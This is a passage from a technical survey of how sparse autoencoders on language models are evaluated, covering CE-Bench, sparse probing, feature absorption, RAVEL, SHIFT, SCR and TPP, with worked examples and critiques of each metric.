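*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) replaces the judge with a fixed set of stories, which makes the evaluation cheaper and exactly repeatable. The stories cover 1,000 familiar subjects from Wikidata, a public database, and GPT-4.1 wrote five pairs about each subject. One story in each pair describes an extreme form of the subject, and the other describes the opposite. For "computer", the first story is about an immensely powerful machine and the second is about a device that can't add two numbers.

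For each story, the benchmark averages every latent's activation over all tokens. If V₁ and V₂ are a latent's averages for the two stories, it calculates

contrast = |V₁ − V₂|

independence = |(V₁ + V₂) − the average of V₁ + V₂ over all pairs|

If a latent averages 5 on the first story and 1 on the second, its contrast is 4. If its usual sum is 2, its independence is also 4. After rescaling, the benchmark keeps the highest contrast and the highest independence found in any latent, which may come from two different latents. The final score is

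contrast + independence − 0.25 × sparsity

where a larger sparsity value lowers the score.

Gulko and colleagues compared the results with SAEBench's explanation scores for 48 SAEs. Adding the sparsity term raised the Spearman rank correlation from 0.55 to 0.71. With the term included, the two benchmarks ranked 77% of SAE pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. However, they chose the weight of 0.25 because it gave the best agreement on these same SAEs, so agreement on new ones may be lower. SAEBench's explanation scores also tend to be higher at low L0, so part of the improvement may come from sparsity's own correlation with those scores. Reporting how well sparsity alone predicts them would show how much the stories contribute. Gulko and colleagues also left Matryoshka SAEs out of the comparison of designs because they had no SAEBench scores for them.

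Agreement with SAEBench supports the suggestion to use CE-Bench as a quick filter while developing SAEs. It can't show that people can understand the latents, because SAEBench's score is itself a proxy. If CE-Bench had a correlation of 0.71 with detection scores, and detection scores had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, all on the same items, the correlation between CE-Bench and the human ratings could be anything from −0.15 to 0.99. Only a direct comparison with human ratings would show how well CE-Bench matches them.

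CE-Bench keeps only the highest values, so one or two responsive latents can decide the result for a story pair, whatever the other thousands do. As with coverage on board games, a wider SAE has more candidates for the maximum, so the higher scores that Gulko and colleagues found for wider SAEs are weak evidence that their latents are generally better. The two stories in a pair also differ in mood and vocabulary, and the latent with the highest contrast may respond to those instead of the subject.

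## Looking for named concepts with sparse probes

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents can detect a concept that people have already named and labelled, such as positive sentiment. This reverses the order used for explanation scores, where evaluators start with a latent and look for words that describe it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) developed sparse probing in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* to study the neurons of language models, and evaluators later applied it to SAEs.

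### From labelled texts to a score

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that may use only k latents. Building and testing one takes six steps:

1. Collect texts with a yes-or-no label, and divide them into training and test texts.
2. Run them through the model and the SAE, and record every latent's activation on every token.
3. Pool the tokens, so that each text has one number per latent. The usual choice is the average over the text.
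4. For each latent, subtract its average on the negative training texts from its average on the positive ones. Keep the k latents with the largest differences, ignoring the sign.
5. Fit a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to these k numbers.
6. Measure how well it classifies the test texts.

Logistic regression turns the k activations into a probability that the concept is present:

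p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s = w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ + b

Suppose k is 1 and the chosen latent averages 0.9 on positive reviews and 0.1 on negative ones. A weight of 10 and an offset of −5 put the dividing line at 0.5, and a review on which the latent averages 0.8 gets a 0.95 probability of being positive.

Step 4 takes a shortcut because an SAE with 16,384 latents has about 10¹⁹ possible sets of five. Gurnee and colleagues also describe slower methods, including one that provably finds the best set when k is small. Karvonen and colleagues use the difference in averages for SAEBench because it is simple and did about as well as more complex methods in Gurnee and colleagues' tests.

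The shortcut can still pick the wrong latent, because it favours latents with large activations. Suppose one latent is always 1 on positive texts and 0 on negative ones. Another averages 12 on positive texts and 10 on negative ones, with a standard deviation of 5 in each class. Step 4 selects the second latent, which classifies only about 58% of texts correctly, although the first would classify them all correctly.

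With k = 1, the score shows whether a single latent tracks the concept, which matters to anyone who reads latents one at a time, while with k = 5 it shows whether a small group does so together. If an SAE has separate latents for praise of books, films and restaurants, its score for positive sentiment may be poor at k = 1 and good at k = 5. If both scores are poor, the concept may be spread over many latents, the SAE may have lost it, or the model may not represent it. A linear probe on the full activation can check whether the model represents the concept.

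### SAEBench and sae-probes

SAEBench has 35 tasks from five datasets. The probes predict a person's profession from a short biography, the product category and sentiment of Amazon reviews, the language of European Parliament documents, the programming language of code, and the topic of news articles. In each task, the probe separates one class from the others in a small group. Karvonen and colleagues cut every text to 128 tokens and drop the first 150 characters of code files because these often contain a licence notice.

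Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected a larger and more varied set of 113 tasks. Some are easy, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, and some are meant to be hard, such as whether a newspaper headline appeared on the front page. They built the set to compare SAE probes with ordinary probes, but the Python package sae-probes, described in *SAE Probes Benchmark*, turns it into a test for any SAE that the SAELens library can load. The package can also limit the number of training examples or make one class rare.

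| | SAEBench | sae-probes |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 35 | 113 |
| Activations used | Average over all tokens | Last token only |
| Training examples per task | 4,000 | Up to 1,024 |
| Probe | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the weights |
| Score | Accuracy | AUC |
| Values of k | 1, 2 and 5 | 1 and 16 in the package's example |

The strength of the L1 penalty affects the result. Kantamneni and colleagues choose it by cross-validation. They try ten strengths, test each on training examples held back from fitting, and keep the best one for the final test.

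AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If two positive texts get 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative texts get 0.5 and 0.1, the positive text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

### Scores are close together

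On Gemma-2-2B, every SAE in SAEBench clearly beat the baseline of 0.65, the score from applying the same procedure to individual coordinates of the residual stream instead of latents. But the SAEs' scores differed little across designs, widths and values of L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that SAEBench scores vary noticeably between training runs, so a small lead is weak evidence that one SAE is better than another.

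Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether newer SAE designs produce better probes. They compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using SAEBench's SAEs with 16,000 latents, and scored each design by its best average AUC at any L0. With 16 latents per probe, newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The baseline of 0.65 is also weak, because the coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Principal components are a better baseline because they at least follow the main directions in which the activations vary. Karvonen and colleagues emphasise k = 1, but they report that the SAEs' lead over principal components grew substantially as k rose from 1 to 5.

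Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, give another reason to want stronger baselines. They study the readout, the matrix that turns a model's final activation into a score for each possible output. The readout amplifies some directions much more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, then for an SAE trained on the output scores, an error in the first direction adds 10,000 times as much to the loss as an equal error in the second. Xiao and Wilson trained SAEs on coordinates without this amplification. On synthetic data, this helped or hurt depending on how they had generated the features.

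This affects what an SAE learns, but it doesn't change how to read an AUC. Multiplying a coordinate by a positive number leaves the texts in the same order, so the AUC stays the same. (It could change which latents step 4 selects, because larger activations produce larger differences.)

In a side test on three small language models and three text-classification datasets, Xiao and Wilson selected the best single coordinate for each class from the readout's own set of perpendicular directions, without using an SAE. This coordinate had a higher AUC than the best latent of their rescaled SAEs in all 18 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.18. The SAEs had only 1,024 latents and the test covered only the final activation, so larger SAEs in middle layers might do better. Still, an evaluator who reports that a latent beats a residual-stream coordinate should also test plausibly meaningful coordinates,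 such as the readout's.

### A good detector may not be a clean latent

Kantamneni and colleagues examined the best single latent for many of their tasks. These examples come from SAEs for Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | What the latent responds to | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text mention a living room? | The English phrase "living room" | 0.99 |
| Is the place in Italy? | Apparently, Italian things | 0.989 |
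| Did an AI write the text? | Full stops and other punctuation | 0.82 |
| Is the headline from the Obama years? | Strings of numbers | 0.78 |
| Is the sentence grammatical? | Ungrammatical text | 0.76 |

The living-room latent follows the words more than the concept. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it was not active on the French phrase. The punctuation latent is predictive because of an accident of the dataset, in which the AI's texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Such accidents are a particular danger in a test that uses only the last token.

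Gurnee and colleagues warn that pooling, which averages a latent's activations over a text, hides the difference between a latent for French in general and one that is active only on French nouns. The noun latent would also identify French documents very well, because almost every document contains some nouns.

The choice of negative examples matters too. In a task to recognise politicians, a latent for people in general will score well if all the negative texts are random words, and a latent for politics in general will score well if they are all names of other people. An evaluator needs both kinds of negative examples to show that a latent is specific to politicians.

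The probe can also compensate for a latent's faults because its threshold is fitted to the data. Suppose a latent is active on every text, at about 2 on positive texts and about 1 on negative ones. A probe with a threshold of 1.5 could be nearly perfect, but someone who took any activation as a sign of the concept would be wrong on every negative text. The probe may also give the latent a negative weight, so a latent can score well by being active when the concept is absent. For example, one of the best latents for recognising male historical figures was active on references to women.

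Low scores can also be misleading. The labels for the grammar task differed from the majority answer of three large language models on 25% of a sample of 1,000 sentences, and the latent often seemed right when it contradicted the label. Precision and recall help diagnose such cases. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that high precision with low recall points to a feature more specific than the label, and that low precision with high recall points to a more general feature or to a unit that responds to several things.

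### Feature splitting

Low recall can also come from feature splitting. For example, a small SAE may have one latent for "mathematics" where a larger one has separate latents for "algebra" and "geometry". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied this using the first letter of a word, which a short program can label exactly.

They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts containing examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activation at that word and trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters. Then they searched the Gemma Scope SAEs for matching latents. In one SAE, two latents matched the letter L, one for words starting with a lowercase l and one for words starting with a capital L.

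Sparse probing can detect such a split. Chanin and colleagues increase k by one at a time and count another split whenever the probe's F1 rises by more than 0.03. For the letter L, F1 rose clearly between k = 1 and k = 2, but for N it barely changed. Splits were more common at low L0. They aren't necessarily a problem, because both latents are easy to find and understand, and some users may prefer to keep the two cases separate.

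### Feature absorption

A latent can also fail to activate on some examples of the concept it seems to represent, which is harder to notice. In an SAE for layer 3, a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", even though the model could spell the word and the linear probe classified it correctly. A different latent, for variants of the word "short", was active instead.

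Chanin and colleagues tested whether the "short" latent carried the information about the first letter in place of the main latent. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent usually was on S words, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe direction. Ablating it harmed the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other latent did. This effect disappeared when they removed the part of its decoder direction along the probe before ablating it.

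They call this feature absorption. It is a version of the earlier "animal" and "dog" example, and it arises because a word like "short" always brings the more general feature with it. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", at right angles and with length 1. Chanin and colleagues describe a range of SAEs with a number δ between 0 and 1:

- The first latent's encoder weights are f₁ − δf₂, and its decoder direction is f₁.
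- The second latent's encoder weights are f₂, and its decoder direction is f₂ + δf₁.

When δ is 0, each latent represents one feature. When δ is 1, absorption is complete. For "short", the activation is f₁ + f₂, so the latents have activations of 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the two activations add up to 2 − δ, so the L1 penalty falls as absorption increases. If 20% of words begin with S but aren't "short", and 5% are "short", the average penalty falls from 0.30λ to 0.25λ.

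This proof allows the second decoder direction to grow longer than 1, which SAE training normally prevents. Absorption still lowers the penalty when the length is fixed at 1, as in the "animal" and "dog" example. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption lets it use one latent instead of two, which leaves room among its k active latents for something else.

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on artificial data with four features and these same frequencies. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When the specific feature could fire only together with the general one, absorption appeared. It also appeared, in a weaker form, when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent was then still active when both features were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

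Absorption makes a latent look more reliable than it is, because the latent's strongest examples all fit its description and don't show which cases it misses. This would be a serious problem for someone who wanted to use a latent to detect deceptive behaviour.

### The absorption score

In their original measure, Chanin and colleagues first use sparse probing to find the main latents for each letter, including cases where a letter is split across several latents. They count a word as absorbed if the linear probe classifies it correctly, none of the main latents activate, and one other latent clearly has the largest ablation effect and points slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

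This rate probably understates absorption, because it misses cases where the main latent is weakly active or several latents share the absorbed information. The metric also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has moved the information about the letter to a later token, so ablating latents at the word has little effect.

The SAEBench version replaces ablation with arithmetic on the probe direction. Each latent contributes its activation multiplied by the cosine between its decoder direction and the probe direction. Let M be the total from the main latents, A the total from the absorbing latents, and P the amount of the model's own activation that lies along the probe direction. A word counts if it meets three conditions:

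1. The linear probe identifies its first letter correctly.
2. M is less than P, so the main latents don't account for the whole feature.
3. A/P is at least a chosen minimum, so other latents make up for some of the shortfall.

The score for the word is then

absorption = A / (A + M)

The SAE's score is the average score of all words that the probe gets right, including those that score 0 because they fail another condition.

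Suppose the activation for "short" has 10 units along the S direction. The main latents supply 2, absorbing latents supply 7, and the SAE fails to reconstruct the remaining unit. The probe is correct, the main latents supply less than the full 10 units, and the absorbing latents supply 70% of them, so the score is 7/(7 + 2), or 0.78. The original measure would count no absorption here because the main latents are still active. If 10 words out of 100 have this score and the others score 0, the SAE's absorption score is 0.078. SAEBench reports 1 minus this value, 0.922, so that higher is better.

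The formula doesn't penalise lost information. If the main latents supplied 0.2 units and the absorbing ones 0.7, the score would also be 7/9, although the SAE would have lost 91% of the feature. The third condition could exclude such cases, but SAEBench sets the minimum to 0. SAEBench also lets any number of latents count as absorbing if each contributes a positive amount.

These loose settings catch absorption that many latents share, but they also count accidental overlap. Suppose the main latents supply all 10 units and 60 unrelated latents are active at strength 5. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,300 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is about 0.017 on average, ignoring the sign. The 30 or so unrelated latents with a positive cosine would add about 2.5 units. The others would roughly cancel this in the reconstruction, but the formula leaves them out, so the score would be 2.5/12.5,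 or 0.2. The second condition would exclude about half of such words, so the average score would be about 0.1 even without any real absorption. This accidental score depends on how many latents are active, so comparisons are safest between SAEs with a similar L0.

### Absorption by width, L0 and design

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ReLU and TopK SAEs that they trained on two other small models. In SAEBench, absorption was worse in wider SAEs and in SAEs with a low L0, and Matryoshka SAEs had the least. The original measure shows the same trends for width and L0.

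In the Gemma Scope collection, absorption kept increasing with width up to one million latents. A wider SAE has room for more latents devoted to single words, and each of these can absorb a letter. Accidental overlap should increase with the number of active latents, so it can't easily explain the effect of L0.

The Matryoshka result makes sense because these SAEs train the first group of latents to reconstruct "short" without the later ones. If that group contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent, its reconstruction would have an error if the "starts with S" latent didn't fire.

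Raising L0 reduces absorption but lowers precision. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, first-letter latents had high precision and low recall at a low L0, and the reverse at a high L0. Their F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, so neither changing the width nor changing L0 fully solves absorption.

Absorption affects only some of a concept's examples, which may explain why ReLU SAEs were the worst design for absorption but scored best on probing with one latent. If a latent misses 5% of the positive examples and half of all examples are positive, its accuracy falls by only 2.5 percentage points.

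### What a spelling test can't diagnose

First letters are convenient because the labels are exact, but they may not be typical. Every word has a fixed first letter, so the letter S has thousands of more specific features beneath it, each of which always implies it. Few other concepts have such a strict hierarchy. Absorption may therefore be rarer for concepts such as sentiment, though the experiment with imperfect co-occurrence suggests it would still occur.

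SAEBench also takes its test words from the model's vocabulary, so it can't measure how often absorption occurs in ordinary text, where a few absorbed words could be very common or very rare. And the test needs a model that represents spelling well, and Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the smaller Pythia-160M does.

Whether a latent counts as splitting or absorption depends partly on the 0.03 threshold. Suppose the main S latent has perfect precision and a recall of 0.90, for an F1 of 0.947. Adding a latent that fires on another 2% of S words raises F1 by 0.011, so it counts as absorbing. Adding one that fires on another 7% raises F1 by 0.037, so it counts as a split and becomes one of the main latents. The two latents may have arisen in the same way, but only the first worsens the SAE's absorption score.

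Finally, the SAEBench version lacks the causal evidence of the original. It shows that the information lies along the probe direction and which latents supply it, but not that the model uses it to spell. Evaluators can apply the same calculation to other pairs in which one concept implies the other, and Karvonen and colleagues mention India and Asia, and pigs and mammals. Each pair would need its own labelled examples and a linear probe that detects the general concept well.

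## Testing whether concepts can be changed separately

A latent that detects a concept perfectly can still be useless for changing it. Suppose a model represents the fact that Paris is in France along one direction, and ten latents each contribute one unit to it. All ten are active exactly when a French city appears, so each would get a perfect F1 as a detector. But setting one to zero leaves nine units in place, and the model will probably still say that Paris is in France. Ablating the latent may also damage another concept it contributes to, such as the French language.

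Intervention tests are used to check for both problems. Karvonen and colleagues use the terms completeness (whether a small set of latents captures all of a concept) and isolation (whether different concepts have different latents). They consider ablation a stricter test of completeness than pushing the model towards a new answer. In the example, a latent that adds 12 units towards "Japan" could change the answer while all ten French latents are still active, but ablation removes "France" only if the experimenter has found all ten.

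### RAVEL: changing a city's country but not its language

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a data set of five kinds of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each kind has at least four attributes. For cities, they include country, continent, language and time zone. The test asks whether some set of latents controls one attribute without affecting the rest:

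1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the latents at the last token of the city's name.
2. Run it on "Paris is in the country of". At the last token of "Paris", replace the values of the chosen country latents with Tokyo's values.
3. Decode the edited latents, put the result back into the residual stream and let the model continue. The answer should now be "Japan".
4. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".

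The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the model gives Tokyo's answer. The isolation score is the share of prompts about another attribute for which it keeps Paris's answer, averaged over the other attributes. The final score is their mean:

disentanglement = (cause + isolation) / 2

Suppose the country changes in 80% of cases, the language stays the same in 60%, and the continent stays the same in 90%. The cause score is then 0.80, the isolation score is 0.75, and the disentanglement score is 0.775.

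The disentanglement score should be compared with 0.5 rather than zero. If the model answers every unedited prompt correctly, leaving the activation unchanged gives an isolation score of 1 and a disentanglement score of at least 0.5. Replacing the entire activation can also reach 0.5, with a cause score of 1.

The first results for SAEs were poor by that standard. On Llama 2 7B, Huang and colleagues' SAE scored 0.49 on cities and other entities that were not in the training data, and 0.47 on new prompt wordings. The best supervised method, a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), scored 0.60 and 0.66. DAS learns directions by intervening on the model during training and adjusting the directions until the model gives the desired answers.

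Part of the SAE's problem may have been how the experimenters selected its latents. They trained a linear classifier to predict each attribute from the latents and kept those with large weights. This finds latents that track the country, but those latents may not determine the model's answer.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, selected latents by their effects instead. They gave each latent a number m between 0 and 1 and set its value to

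(1 − m) × value for Paris + m × value for Tokyo

Training adjusts m to make the model's answers correct, and gradually forces m towards 0 or 1. A latent with the value 6 for Paris and 2 for Tokyo might be set to 4 halfway through training, but ends at 6 or 2. The training loss doesn't penalize replacing many latents, so the method tests whether any set of latents, however large, separates the attributes.

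Chaudhary and Geiger tested four SAEs on country and continent, with individual neurons (here, coordinates of the residual stream) as the baseline and DAS as the upper reference point. The table gives the share of correct answers, in per cent, for the second of GPT-2 small's layers:

| | Changing the country: country | Changing the country: continent | Changing the continent: continent | Changing the continent: country |
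|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 48 | 97 |
| Best SAE | 95 | 51 | 49 | 97 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 99 |

The best SAE's average of 73% may reflect almost no separation between country and continent. When the goal is to change only the country, replacing everything would get the country right, but would get the continent right only if the two cities share one. When the goal is to change only the continent, replacing nothing would have the same result. If about half of the pairs share a continent, these two crude strategies would score nearly the same as the neurons and the SAE. The neuron results fit this explanation, because the method replaced 89% of the neurons to change the country and only 12% to change the continent.

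The other three SAEs did worse than neurons, partly because of their poor reconstructions. Without any replacement, the best SAE's reconstruction preserved 95% of the model's answers about cities, while one of the others preserved only 1%. The experiment used only 40 cities, all with one-token names, and the SAEs date from 2024. But the DAS result shows that GPT-2 small represents country and continent in separable directions, so the model itself does not prevent the two from being changed separately.

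### RAVEL in SAEBench

SAEBench selects latents the same way as Chaudhary and Geiger. It trains the selection on 7,000 examples, half for cause and half for isolation, and tests it on another 3,000. The attributes are country, continent and language for cities, and country of birth, field and gender for Nobel laureates.

As an upper reference point, Karvonen and colleagues trained a supervised method that learns its own directions as well as which of them to replace. It reached 0.87. If leaving the activation alone scores about 0.5, an SAE that scores 0.70 is a little over halfway to what supervision can achieve:

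(0.70 − 0.50) / (0.87 − 0.50) = 0.54

Unlike SCR and TPP, this test does not add the SAE's reconstruction error back after the edit, because doing so often lowered the score by about 0.02. A low score can therefore come from information the SAE lost, as well as from latents that mix attributes. Mixing may explain why SAEs with a high L0 do better on RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a very sparse SAE has to combine several concepts in each active latent, as the "red triangle" latent did.

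RAVEL can also penalise an SAE for representing the model correctly. It rewards an edit that changes a city's country to Japan without changing its continent to Asia, even though the model's answers then contradict each other. If the model worked out the continent from the country, editing its real country feature would change both, and an SAE that had found that feature would lose points for isolation. Huang and colleagues found that country and language were hard to separate with all five supervised methods they tried, as were latitude and longitude. They regard such failures as information about how the model organises its knowledge. Comparing an SAE with supervised methods helps to show whether the SAE is at fault, as the comparison with linear probes did for chess.

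### SHIFT: removing gender from a profession classifier

The next test began as a practical application. A classifier may learn an unwanted cue because the cue predicts the labels in its training data. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) proposed SHIFT, in which a person examines what the relevant latents respond to and removes the ones that should not affect the classification.

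They demonstrated it on short biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly, and nothing in the labels showed which of the two the classifier was supposed to learn. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The procedure had four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model.
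2. Estimate how much ablating each latent would affect the classifier's output. The estimate multiplies the change in the latent by the classifier's sensitivity to it, averaged over several points between the latent's normal value and zero. This identified 67 latents.
3. Look at the texts that most strongly activate each latent and the words it makes more likely. The researchers judged that 55 of the 67 had nothing to do with profession. Many of them concerned gender.
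4. Ablate those 55 latents and, if desired, train the classifier further on the original biased data.

| | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After ablating 55 latents | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| After ablating 55 neurons | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

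Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so the ideal is about 50%. The worst group is the one with the lowest profession accuracy, for example female professors. The neurons had an unfair advantage because the researchers picked them using the gender labels in the balanced data, but ablating them still helped much less. The researchers could not have picked them by inspection, because almost none of the neurons made sense to a person.

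A much simpler method, deleting gendered words from the biographies, also performs well, which weakens what looked like strong evidence that SAEs are useful. Marks acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that this means the task is easier than he had thought, and that he is now less confident that SHIFT would work on a more complicated one.

He also argued that the result leaves the main idea intact. In his view, the impressive part was that a person can remove a known cue without any labelled data that separate it from the intended signal, not that the gender cue was discovered. Another participant thought that such data could probably be created in practice with serious effort.

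Deleting words needs no gender labels either, so the biography task doesn't show an advantage for SHIFT even in the situation Marks describes. The argument is stronger for cues that no list of words can capture. One of his examples is a model that gives people answers matching their existing beliefs instead of its best estimate of the correct answer. An experiment on such a cue would be a much better test of SHIFT.

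### Spurious correlation removal

SHIFT depends on a person's judgement, so it is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) automates it. Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on biased data as before, but replace the person with a second probe trained to predict the unwanted cue. They rank the latents by the absolute value of their contribution to this probe and ablate the top 20.

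A latent with activation z and decoder direction d contributes

z × (w · d)

to the score of a probe with weights w. If z is 4 and w · d is 0.5, ablating the latent lowers the probe's score by 2.

The final measure is the classifier's accuracy at the intended task on balanced data:

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (ideal accuracy − accuracy before)

The ideal accuracy is that of a probe trained directly on the intended concept. Suppose that a biased classifier identifies professions with an accuracy of 0.60, that ablation raises this to 0.74, and that the ideal classifier reaches 0.95. Then

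SCR = (0.74 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.40

The ablation has closed 40% of the gap. By the same formula, the original SHIFT experiment would score 0.86 before further training, and ablating neurons would score 0.44. These scores can't be compared with SAEBench's because SHIFT ablated latents from SAEs at many places in the model, while SCR uses one SAE at a time.

SAEBench runs the test on eight pairs of classes. Four are pairs of professions, such as surgeon and psychologist, with gender as the unwanted cue. The other four are pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews, such as books and CDs, with sentiment as the cue.

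Automation changed what the test measures, because the second probe needs labels for gender, which SHIFT was designed to do without. SCR therefore gives some evidence about whether the SAE separates the two concepts, but little about whether a person could find and remove an unwanted cue unaided. Karvonen and colleagues did check, with both people and a language model, that the selected latents were understandable and matched the target concepts.

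A low SCR score can have two causes. Ablating the 20 latents may have left much of the gender information in place, or it may have also removed information about profession. The second would happen if a latent combined the two concepts, such as a latent for "female nurse". Measuring gender accuracy after the ablation, as Marks and colleagues did for SHIFT, would distinguish the two causes. If gender accuracy is still 80%, the ablation was incomplete. If it is near 50% and profession accuracy is also poor, the latents probably combined the two concepts.

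The score is also sensitive to noise when the gap between the biased and ideal classifiers is small. With 1,000 test texts, an accuracy of 0.74 has a standard error of about 0.014. An error of this size moves the score in the example by 0.04, but would move it by 0.14 if the gap were only 0.10. Chanin's audit found SCR and the next measure, TPP, unreliable.

### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs data in which two kinds of label can be made to coincide, but targeted probe perturbation (TPP) works with any set of texts sorted into several classes. For TPP, SAEBench uses five professions and five Amazon product categories as classes.

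The evaluator first trains one probe per class, such as "dentist" against a random mixture of the other professions. For each class, the evaluator then selects the latents that contribute most to its probe. This time, only latents that count in favour of the class are eligible. The evaluator ablates one class's latents at a time and measures how much accuracy every probe loses. With five classes, this gives five effects on the intended probes and 20 on other probes.

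TPP = average loss for the target probe − average loss for the other probes

Suppose that ablating a class's latents costs its own probe 0.30 on average, for instance by lowering the "dentist" probe from 0.95 to 0.65, and costs the others 0.04. Then

TPP = 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26

Anyone who implements TPP from the SAEBench paper should check the sign. The printed formula subtracts the accuracy before ablation from the accuracy after it, so a loss of 0.30 enters as −0.30. The example would then score

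(−0.30) − (−0.04) = −0.26

The reported scores are positive and treat higher as better, so they must use the opposite sign.

The highest possible score is well below 1. If half of the test texts belong to the target class, a probe that has lost all its information is still right half the time. A probe that starts at 0.95 accuracy can therefore lose at most 0.45, so a score of 0.26 is more than half of the maximum.

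The subtraction also hides whether a poor score comes from incomplete latents or from latents that several classes share. If the target probe loses 0.10 in accuracy and the others lose nothing, TPP is 0.10. If the target probe loses 0.30 and the others lose 0.20, TPP is also 0.10. The first SAE's latents are specific to the concept but capture too little of it, while the second's strongly affect the target class but also affect the other classes. Reporting both losses is better than reporting only their difference.

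TPP can also miss entanglement with concepts that have no probe. An SAE whose "dentist" latents also carried information about gender could get an excellent score, because TPP checks only for damage to the accountant, architect, attorney and filmmaker probes. SCR is better in this respect because it pairs concepts that are easy to confuse.

Both measures are fast because they use stored activations and don't run the rest of the language model, so their only evidence comes from probes that the experimenter trained. RAVEL takes much longer, but it tests whether the edit changes what the model writes.

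### Supervised dictionaries on a known task

Another approach is to build a good dictionary by hand for one task and compare an SAE with it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for a task that researchers had already traced through GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Some attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer, detect which name occurs twice and where. Later heads use this information to copy the other name.

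Three attributes describe each prompt: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John) and which of them comes first. A supervised dictionary has one vector for each value of each attribute. To find the vector for "the indirect object is Mary", Makelov and colleagues average the activations of all prompts for which this is true and subtract the average over all prompts. The reconstruction is then

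x̂ = average + vector(indirect object) + vector(subject) + vector(order)

To change Mary to Paul, Makelov and colleagues subtract Mary's vector from the activation and add Paul's. If the average activation is (2, 2) over all prompts, (3, 2) over prompts with Mary and (2, 4) over prompts with Paul, then subtracting the overall average gives (1, 0) for Mary's vector and (0, 2) for Paul's. An activation of (3.5, 2.5) therefore becomes (2.5, 4.5). Averages work here because the attributes vary independently in these prompts. When attributes don't vary independently, they recommend fitting all the vectors together by linear regression.

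The researchers first checked whether the supervised dictionary was good enough to use as a standard. For each edit, they also replaced the original activation with one from a prompt that contained the new name, and compared the results. The model predicted the same next word in both cases more than 80% of the time. Other choices of attributes did no better. This check is essential on any new task, because a bad choice of attributes would produce a poor dictionary.

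The test for SAEs requires no assumptions about what the latents mean. Given the activations from the original and changed prompts, a search program chooses at most k latents to remove or add to bring the original activation as close as possible to the changed one. It can choose different latents for every prompt, so the test does not penalize an SAE for dividing the task in an unexpected way.

Makelov and colleagues trained one group of SAEs on the task's own prompts and another on general web text:

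- **SAEs trained on the task** could change the order of the names with two to six latents, and could change the indirect object to a small extent. The results for the subject were unclear, because doing nothing often gave the right prediction already.
- **SAEs trained on general text** often needed 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect. Some of these edits removed nearly everything in the reconstruction, so they amounted to replacing the activation.

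As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the task with fixed, random decoder directions. These were much worse than the ordinary task SAEs at changing attributes separately, but about as good as the SAEs trained on general text. The control SAEs had the advantage of training on the right prompts, and the researchers didn't tune their SAEs thoroughly. Still, a general-purpose SAE that changes attributes no better than random directions do has not isolated those attributes in any useful way.

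The same SAEs did much better in a test of understandability. Many latents in the general SAEs had a high F1 score for a simple description, such as a particular name in a particular position, and the descriptions matched the known role of each attention head. An evaluator who tested only detection would have concluded that the SAEs had found the right concepts.

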